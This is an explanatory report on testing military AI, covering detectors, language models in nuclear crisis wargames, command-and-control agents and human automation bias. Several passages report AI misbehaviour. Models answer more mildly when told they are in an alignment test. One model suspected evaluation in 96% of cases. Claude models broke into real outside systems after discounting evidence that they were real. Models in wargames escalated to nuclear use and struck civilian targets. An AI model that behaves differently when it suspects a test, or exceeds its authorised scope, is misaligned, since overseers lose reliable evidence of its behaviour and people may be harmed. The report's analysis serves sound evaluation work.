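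Precision can fall even when the detector works as before. Suppose the corps destroys 15 of the 20 launchers. At the 0.80 threshold, the detector finds four of the remaining five and still flags about 64 other vehicles, so precision drops from 20% to 6%. An officer who learned in the first week that one detection in five was real would trust the tool far too much by the fourth week.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's algorithms identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and did far worse in snow. These are the best-known public figures on Maven, but they come without a definition of "correct", so they could measure precision, recall or a mixture. Developers have had more than two years since the report to improve the software. No newer accuracy figure appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether today's detectors match soldiers or how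 well they perform in snow.

### Rare cases and decoys

A test score is an average, so common cases dominate it. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance and the detector mistakes every ambulance for a launcher, its overall accuracy drops by only a tenth of a percentage point. A test set of 3,000 vehicles would contain about three ambulances, too few for the errors to be noticeable in the overall score. Testers can solve this by deliberately collecting pictures of ambulances and reporting the error rate for them separately, but only if they realize in advance that ambulances need testing.

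The average becomes even less useful against an enemy, who can choose what the detector sees. Suppose the detector mistakes 90% of plywood decoys for launchers. Peacetime pictures contain hardly any decoys, so this weakness barely affects the score. If the enemy then sets out 200 decoys, the detector flags 180 of them at the 0.80 threshold, along with 64 other vehicles and 16 real launchers, and precision falls from 20% to 6%. The enemy can learn which designs work by watching which decoys draw fire, without access to the software.

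Testers can prepare for enemy deception by having a team try to fool the detector. Developers learn about a real weakness if the team succeeds, but they learn less if it fails, because the enemy will have months to try and a strong reason to keep trying. Decoys fool people too, so a fair test compares the detector with analysts looking at the same pictures.

### Why the same question gets different answers

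Language models write partly by chance. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If two officers ask whether to strike a bridge, and the model gives "wait" a probability of 55% and "strike" 45%, they could easily get opposite advice. Each answer would come with fluent reasons, because the probabilities for each word depend on the words before it.

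Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so both officers would normally read "wait". But "strike" was almost as probable, and repeating the question would no longer reveal that. Wording the question slightly differently could still change the answer to "strike".

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models change their answers when asked the same question again. Researchers from CSIS, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the Pentagon, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. They varied which country was making the decision and added extra sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five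 times, shuffling the order of the options each time. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

A model's five answers all matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, with a range from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

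An officer who asks a model once sees only one of the answers it might give. Asking five times takes little effort and would show how far the advice varies. But consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show whether a panel of experts would have agreed more often.

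### How wording changes the advice

In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding two sentences, one calling the crisis a threat to the state's survival and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. It made no clear difference to the other five models.

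*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found a bigger change from adding a single sentence to the prompt. The experiment asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described each of five factors as either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. This gives 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, then did so again with an added sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average rating fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for all 20 models.

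The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) had similarly found that domestic support and the chance of victory mattered most. With the sentence, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models, mainly because the chance of success counted for less. There was only weak evidence that civilian victims counted for more.

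If a model gives milder answers whenever a prompt looks like a test, tests will make it seem milder than it is in the field. Chupilkin's added sentence was unusually blunt, and the experiment doesn't show that models react the same way to subtler signs of a test or that they intend to deceive anyone. Testers can check for the effect with little effort by writing some prompts that look like ordinary staff work and comparing the answers.

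### Crisis games and targeting tests

Tests that ask single questions can't show how a model behaves when one decision leads to the next. Much of the research on that follows *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which models played invented countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. In the same year, Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a game about a US–China crisis. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found escalation in 12 newer models similar to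 that in Rivera's study.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

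In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by Gemini's choice and twice by accident. No model picked any of the eight concessions available. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level 17% of the time and lost every time it played another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight.

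The 95% may overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon, because Payne counts every action at or above the level of tactical use, and some of the higher levels are threats of a larger strike. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of GPT-5.2's change, as Payne acknowledges.

GPT-5.2 also took part in the study by Jensen and colleagues, where it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Part of the contrast arises because Payne counted games instead of answers. A model that chose nuclear use on 2% of turns would do so at least once in about 20% of games lasting 11 turns, the average for games with a deadline. Payne also included high-level threats, which explains some more of the difference. The rest of the wide gap between 20% and every game probably comes from the set-up, in which the model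 faced an opponent and could lose. A tester who had seen only its answers to single questions would not have predicted how GPT-5.2 played.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest that the escalation comes from the game's objectives and not from the models. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries faced a border crisis. When the AI players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times and accept that so few runs can't settle the question. Their players also wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, which may have affected the results. But if they are right, escalation is still a risk in military planning, because a headquarters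 nearly always gives its planning tools an objective.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's game to study which targets models choose. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations of a 14-turn air conflict, controlling all six countries. Each country could take three actions per turn from a menu of 30, five of which were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Gemini chose at least one of these strikes in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7%.

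The choices also got worse as the simulations went on. Drinkall estimated the civilian casualties for each strike on a civilian or dual-use site, such as a port or a power plant. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Testing with single questions would not have revealed this trend.

Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' choices. Each simulation involved 252 choices, with six countries each taking three actions per turn for 14 turns. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, or about 1.4% of those choices, and Gemini averaged 0.90, or less than 0.4%. Random picks from the menu would have been civilian strikes 17% of the time, so all three models mostly avoided civilian targets. But Llama's rate, about one in 70, would be far too high for a staff that handles hundreds of proposals a day. Drinkall notes that half the menu was strikes,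 which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. All three models are also well behind those available now.

### From playing a president to advising a staff

An officer could fairly object that these games don't resemble staff work. The models act alone as heads of state and choose from a fixed list of options, and nobody can overrule them. A staff asks a model to summarise reports or draft three options, and trained people then check and change the result. The staff's tool also comes with its own instructions and documents, and Jensen and colleagues accept that such a system may behave differently from the model without them. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. Across all their topics, models that chose it mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, as a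 staff officer might.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the games' percentages as forecasts. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Scale AI opposes it in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). None of these 2025 and 2026 studies gave officers a model's advice and recorded what they did with it.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of students had received in four training simulations, on subjects including Taiwan and Greenland. Depending on the model, the models made the same choices as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students roughly 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

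The result is a reason not to use models in place of human players, although a choice that differs from a student's isn't necessarily worse. The students also chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation during a game isn't unique to models.

The objection is weaker against the findings on repetition and wording, because these concern the text a model produces, whatever its role. If a planning tool omits "wait an hour" from its list of options in two runs out of five, some staffs will start with different options than others for no military reason.

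Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that wargames can expose a system's failures but cannot show that it is safe. On this view, a bad result in a wargame is a reason to test the tool that a staff actually uses, but that test is still needed after a good result. Matlin also argues that no wargame run with language models should inform real plans without an auditable safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for that use.

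### What a clean test can establish

Testing can put an upper limit on how often a serious failure happens. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a system passes all n trials, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made that chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

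If a system completes 30 trials without a failure, testers can put its failure rate below about 1 in 10. Completing 300 without a failure lowers that limit to about 1 in 100, and completing about 3,000 lowers it to 1 in 1,000. A single failure in the 3,000 raises the limit to about 1 in 630, and testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1 in 1,000.

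A test must include enough examples of the objects whose error rate it is meant to measure. To show that a detector mistakes fewer than one ambulance in 1,000 for a launcher, testers need about 3,000 pictures of ambulances. If they use 3,000 pictures of assorted vehicles, only three of which show ambulances, and the detector labels those three correctly, they can rule out only error rates above 63% for ambulances.

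The trials also have to be independent. Pictures from one drone flight share the same light and weather and often show the same vehicles, so 3,000 pictures from 30 flights may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. If all the flights took place in summer, the limit holds only for summer. If the developers study the failures and correct the model, they need new pictures for the next test, because the model may have improved only on the failures they studied.

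With enough flights, a corps could meet these conditions for a vehicle detector. Crisis advice is much harder to test this way. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave thousands of answers and never recommended using nuclear weapons. But answers about the same scenario are not independent, and there were only 76 escalation scenarios. Three divided by 76 is about 4%, so these results don't rule out that the model would recommend nuclear use in one crisis in 25. Even that limit assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of real crises, but two experts wrote them. In Payne's study, Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5, reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games.

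Nobody can test a language model's crisis advice on 3,000 independent crises that resemble the next one, so tests of this advice can find faults and compare models but can't show that serious errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000. Enough test cases could be found if the same model had a narrower job. For example, an army could have it summarise 3,000 past supply reports from many units and seasons, then check every ammunition figure against the originals.

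## Testing AI agents for command and control

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and said the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. They did not say who would run the tests, what the tests would measure or what result would stop the project.

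The Pentagon's AI office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir and Lumbra, a startup founded by a former CIA officer and a former special forces officer, supply technology. According to Lisbeth Perez of the news site MeriTalk, officials said that the first uses would be decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that units would share a common network of agents instead of each building their own.

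### What the Pentagon has fielded since

More than five months later, there appears to be no public report of a command using Agent Network and no published test result. The Pentagon does use other agents. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Maven Agent Studio, which gives Maven users assistants with their own data and tools. Lumbra says its agents already run on a top-secret network, according to Wheatley's *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* (2026). The company also says its platform traces each claim an agent makes to its source and evaluates agents before and after deployment, but the article gives no results. Army Cyber Command has planned a whole cyber protection team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

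Defense personnel have also built more than half a million agents with a Google tool, according to Defense One's Google-sponsored page *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. That count does not separate agents that sort email from agents that support operations. An intelligence security official said in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast Agent Network and six related projects deploy AI, according to Air University.

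### From one output to a chain of actions

A launcher detector receives an image and returns a label, which a tester can compare with the truth. An agent receives a goal, such as warning the staff of any launcher that could hit a port. It might then work like this:

1. It chooses its sources, searching last night's satellite images but not the traffic cameras.
2. It finds a truck at the edge of a wood. Its memory holds a launcher seen two kilometres away on Tuesday, and it treats the two as the same vehicle.
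3. It calls a tool that requests a drone. The drone is busy, so it uses an older radar image.
4. It delegates to two subagents, which are agents working for the first one. One looks for weapons within range and the other for civilians nearby.
5. It combines their answers into a recommendation to strike.

The officer sees only the recommendation, but a tester has to judge the whole sequence of steps, which engineers call a trajectory. The recommendation could be right even though step 2 was a guess. Both subagents could also do their jobs and the recommendation still be wrong, if the truck belongs to a farmer and nobody checked the traffic cameras, which would have shown it leaving the farm.

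### What tests take for granted

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, an August 2026 study by Ulysse Richard, Heather Frase and colleagues, examines how much confidence existing tests can justify in such systems. It organises the answer as an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument connecting them. The claim might be that the agent reports 90% of launchers near a port within an hour, and the evidence might be that it did so in 300 exercise runs. The argument explains why the agent should perform similarly in war, for example because the agent, its data and the enemy's methods will be much the same as in the exercises.

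Richard and colleagues find the problem in the argument that connects test results to expected behaviour in the field. A program office can have a precise claim and a long test report, and meet every procedural requirement, without a good reason to expect the system to behave in the field as it did in testing. To find out why, they extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones. They then examined what each practice assumes about the system under test and identified eight assumptions in four groups.

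| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | An agent works out its actions as it goes |
| | They know the inputs in advance | It chooses what to look up, and may follow instructions hidden in a document |
| | The connected systems are fixed | New tools and subagents can join after approval |
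| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early differences grow |
| | Results hold until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| | The goal stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents send each other free text, written on the spot |
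| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and intervene in time | Agents work fast, change, and delegate to other agents |

The first assumption matters because testers can't try every case, so they sort cases into classes and test a few from each. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and also moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who samples only one may pick the harmless maintenance move.

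The number of possible inputs is also very large. CSIS cites reporting that Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. An agent that consulted five of them could choose among about 1.4 billion combinations.

These weaknesses are inferences from how agents work. The study is based on public documents and a dozen interviews, and did not involve running any agents. Classified programs may have better methods. The study also leaves supervisability mostly unassessed, because measuring it takes experiments with people.

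### A naval map and a campaign plan

Two of the study's five scenarios show how a successful test can mislead. In one, an agent maintains a shared map for a group of warships. It combines data from ship radar, patrol aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied reports, and requests more wherever it assesses the map as incomplete. It also carries the map over from one watch of officers to the next.

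Suppose testers want to know how radar jamming affects the map. They run the scenario 20 times with jamming and 20 times without, and find more errors in the jammed runs. But in those runs the agent also stopped asking for radar data and used allied reports that were an hour old. The testers cannot tell how many of the errors came from the jamming and how many from the agent's choice to use old reports. Better radar would fix the first kind, and a rule about old reports would fix the second. The agent also decides what counts as a gap in the map, so it may report that the map is complete when it has never searched the bay where a ship is hiding.

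An agent's memory can also carry errors from one watch to the next. Suppose a patrol aircraft identifies a fishing boat at 22:00. At 02:00 a similar contact appears some distance away, and the agent records it as the same boat. The officer who takes over at 04:00 sees two entries for a fishing boat, and nothing shows that the first was a crew's sighting and the second was the agent's inference. If the second contact is a missile boat, the new watch begins with a wrong identification. The agent's memory has changed since testing, but its software version has not, so the navy's records still list it as the tested system and no rule requires another test. Wiping the memory at each change of watch would restore the tested state, but it would also remove the continuity that the navy wanted from the agent.

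In the other scenario, an agent helps a headquarters plan a campaign over a long period. It stores earlier options, revises them when the weather or the enemy's position changes, and assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents. Their plans could conflict. The supply subagent might keep a brigade on the west bank of a river until Thursday, while the strike subagent's plan relies on the brigade's guns having crossed on Wednesday and the reconnaissance subagent sends its drones to cover a crossing on Friday. Each plan is sensible and would pass its own test, so the contradiction appears only when the agent combines them. Human planners would have had to talk to one another, and would probably have checked where the brigade was.

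The obvious solution is to test the whole assembly, but this takes many runs because the same inputs can produce different plans. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Models that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. They cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. The attacker chose that combination to cause harm, so the 43% figure does not estimate the risk in a planning tool, but it does show that testing two models separately can miss a danger.

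### Twenty steps at 99%

An agent's errors build up over its steps, as errors do over many images of one item. If an agent takes 20 independent steps and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 100 steps, the chance falls to 37%. For a 20-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must be right about 99.95% of the time.

The steps of a real task are seldom independent, however. If each of 20 steps is 99% reliable, the success rate for the whole task can be as high as 99% if all the errors fall in the same few tasks, perhaps those with an outdated map. It drops to 80% if no task has more than one error. Only runs of the whole task can narrow that range.

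Agents can also check their work. If the agent catches and repairs 80% of its errors before moving on, each step fails 0.2% of the time and the whole task succeeds about 96% of the time. If it catches only 20%, the task succeeds about 85% of the time. A low catch rate is more likely when the error comes from the data, because rereading an outdated report will not reveal that the launcher has left, though checking a new image might. Passing work between agents can make matters worse if one agent restates another's guess as fact.

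Defense One reports a more basic objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, so it will make up answers to tasks that need more. That limit applies to a model working alone, but an agent can pass a routing problem to an ordinary optimiser. Testers then need to know whether the agent chose the right optimiser and gave it the right data.

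### Ten narrower claims

No public testing method supports a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". Richard and colleagues set out ten narrower claims for the first three groups of assumptions, and methods that might support each.

| Claim | How testers could support it | What remains weak |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded mission | Sample scenarios from a declared set of conditions | The enemy need not stay within the set |
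| Testers can recognise a bad path behind a good answer | Review the steps in the log | Expert time; automated judges make errors |
| Software checks critical actions against rules | Block forbidden actions before they take effect | Many goals are too vague to write as rules |
| Testers can tell real change from ordinary variation | Repeat runs from the same starting point | Averages can hide local instability |
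| They can find the cause of a change | Replay runs, altering one memory at a time | Logs show what the agent used, not what mattered |
| Corrections reach every copy in time | Trace what depends on a false record | The error may spread faster than the correction |
| Any gap between the team and its parts is measured | Test the whole team in different arrangements | Too many combinations |
| Messages between agents are open to testing | Garble messages and watch the next agent | Free text has no fixed specification |
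| Testers can trace failures to their origin | Plant known faults at handovers | Well-formed but false content passes checks |
| They notice new abilities or goals | Monitor how agents work together | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The idea of a mission boundary comes from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle and then test it in a sample of those conditions. A headquarters could declare that its agent may propose supply routes for up to 20 units in one region, using five named data sources. Testers could sample cases within that boundary, which they could not do in the same way for a mission like "support the campaign". The comparison with cars is imperfect because an enemy, unlike the weather, can learn which sources the agent trusts and feed false reports into them.

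Enforced constraints depend less on predicting the agent. A separate program between the agent and its tools can block any order to the artillery system that lacks a named officer's approval. Testers can examine that program like ordinary software, but it can enforce only rules that someone can write precisely. The Pentagon could use such a program to enforce its statement that Agent Network does not strike targets. Its statement that the network does not select targets is harder to enforce, because an agent that shows a commander three options out of 40 has already done some of the selecting.

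A staff could measure variation by running the planner 50 times from the same starting memory. If four of the 50 plans leave a bridge unprotected, the true rate of that error is probably between 2% and 19%. If 20 of 50 plans leave it unprotected a month later, the planner has changed, even if its version number is the same. The staff could look for the cause by running the same inputs through a frozen copy of the approved planner. If the frozen copy's plans still protect the bridge, the likely cause is the memory that the working planner has built up.

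Using a second language model as a judge to grade the runs saves time, but Richard and colleagues report that none of the judges in the first expert-checked comparison did well on every type of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to pick out runs that need a closer look, and advise against using them to certify an agent.

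### Giving evidence an expiry date

Because an agent changes in use, Richard and colleagues treat fielding it as an ongoing decision. They propose setting conditions in advance for when test evidence expires, and naming an owner for the risk that remains. They take the idea from civilian regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets medical device makers obtain approval for a defined range of future changes.

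For the supply agent, a certificate might last 90 days. It would lapse sooner if someone changed the model, added a data source or subagent, or moved the agent to another region, or if weekly test results fell outside the measured range. The agent could then keep running but go back to a smaller job, such as listing units short of fuel while people plan the routes, until the new tests are complete.

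The time needed for a renewal depends mostly on expert review. Suppose a renewal takes 300 runs of 20 minutes each. Ten computers can finish them in ten hours, but an expert who spends 15 minutes checking each run needs 75 hours. A staff that adds a subagent every week would need almost two full-time experts to check the results. Adding subagents in monthly batches could save much of that time.

Nobody yet knows how much change should trigger a new test. A tight limit would interrupt useful work whenever the agent adapted properly to events, and a loose one would let it drift. Adjusting the limit to match recent behaviour is also risky, because a slow decline would then count as normal. Comparing the agent with a fixed reference, such as the frozen copy, guards against that.

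### When a model suspects a test

Advanced models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

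A test can still be valid when a model suspects it, since the model may behave the same way regardless. But in Chupilkin's experiment, announcing a test made all 20 models milder. Suppose an agent skips a required check on 2% of ordinary missions but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of 300 trial runs, only about 12 runs show its ordinary behaviour, and there is an almost 80% chance that it skips the check in none of the 300. Testers who saw 300 clean runs would put the failure rate below 1%, when in the field it is 2%. More runs of the same kind would help little, because 24 in every 25 would not show the agent's ordinary behaviour.

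An agent has more chances to detect that it is being tested than a single-output tool, such as a detector that receives one image, because it can find that the files all have the same date or that nobody answers its messages. Testers can reduce such clues by replaying recorded missions. They can also compare runs in which the model's output mentions a test with runs in which it does not.

AI agents have already made the opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a simulated one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. An agent at a headquarters could likewise mistake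 a real operation for an exercise, and an instruction to be careful in real operations would then have no effect. A gate that blocks unapproved fire orders would still work, because it does not depend on whether the agent believes the operation is real.

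## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Because tests cannot rule out serious errors, armed forces rely on a person to check the software's output before anyone acts on it. How much this helps depends on how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject correct output.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, produces two kinds of mistake. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), calls them errors of commission and omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving a truck as a launcher because the software labelled it one, although the image shows hay bales on the back. An analyst makes an error of omission by skipping the next valley because the software flagged nothing there.

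The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. An officer who saw the detector fail in snow might ignore its correct detections in summer. A general warning about automation bias could make this worse, because staff would still not know which outputs to doubt.

According to the CSET study, time pressure, workload and stress can lead reviewers either to approve whatever is on the screen or to fall back on what they already expected to see.

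People made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). An analyst who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to open the next image, so analysts may check a more accurate detector less carefully.

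Training helps only if people keep practising. When ice caused the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 to switch off in 2009, the crew stalled the aircraft and it crashed into the Atlantic. Analysts worried that automation had worn down pilots' skills by leaving them few chances to fly in difficult conditions. Military analysts who seldom find a launcher without AI could lose skill in the same way. Liang reports that the Senate committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of essential skills.

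There is much less evidence on rank. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin list sergeants and mid-career and senior officers among the groups researchers still need to test.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system. Its software tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles automatically or only after a soldier approves. Like target reviewers, its crews had to notice when a label was wrong, although Patriot is not used to decide where to send troops.

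Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Crews trained with rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them another reason to trust it. According to the CSET study, crews learned from all three to react quickly and not to question the system.

Conditions over Iraq then turned out very different from those the Patriot crews had prepared for. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days the crews might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones.

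On 23 March a Patriot battery tracked a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The software classified it as an anti-radar missile, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew fired, killing both men on board. A day later an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi one and fired at its radar. The Army then introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense, but on 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. In all, two of the system's 11 launches hit allied aircraft.

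In some of these incidents, the system was waiting for a soldier's approval, and the soldier approved an attack on a misidentified track. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

The crews were only part of the problem. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces such accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot's tracking lost precision when its computer ran for too long. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave the patch low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. Crew members reviewing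 the system's output have little chance of catching such an error if nobody has told them about the fault.

### Aegis and the opposite mistake

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job on warships, and its software offers a similar range of modes, from manual identification to automatic firing, but the two services used their systems differently.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
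| Usual practice | Automatic engagement by default | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills | Manuals that warn of equipment failures |
| Best-known accident | Crews accepted wrong identifications | A crew acted against a correct one |

In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats, and its crew had received warnings of an attack that weekend. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They shot down the plane, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people.

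Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, but the earlier CSET study says the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing them. If so, a clearer display might have helped more than greater trust in the software.

The contrast between the services is also not clear-cut. The Navy training manual quoted in the CSET study dates from 1991, three years after the accident, so it is not evidence of how the Vincennes crew was trained. Under the manual, sailors should send aircraft to look at a contact that does not identify itself, because the identification equipment may be faulty, but if time is short they should assume the contact is an enemy. The Navy's approach therefore gives reviewers another source of information only when there is time to use it. A crew short of time could have followed the manual and still fired on the Tornado, which did not identify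 itself.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Accidents can show how review fails, but experiments are needed to measure how often. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Each person went through the same steps:

1. They learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail, and practised on five images.
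2. In each of ten further rounds they had ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft that was partly hidden.
3. In most rounds they then received advice, either from an AI or from a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested or as still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.
4. They kept their answer or changed it.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. A short introductory course could therefore make staff too trusting. There is less evidence about expertise, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

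In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the image showed enough to check the advice, they estimated that cadets switched to a wrong answer about 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, and the comparison group about 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

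Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education explains the cadets' better judgement, though they did not test this. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice images right. The comparison group got 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap in judgement remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but an officer who is expert in aircraft might still do worse on satellite images of trucks.

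The study's other main result, that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, is probably an overestimate. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, for a total of 1,180, and should have received AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524. The analysis covers nearly that many, 516, so it appears to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right would then count as rejecting the advice because they didn't change their answer.

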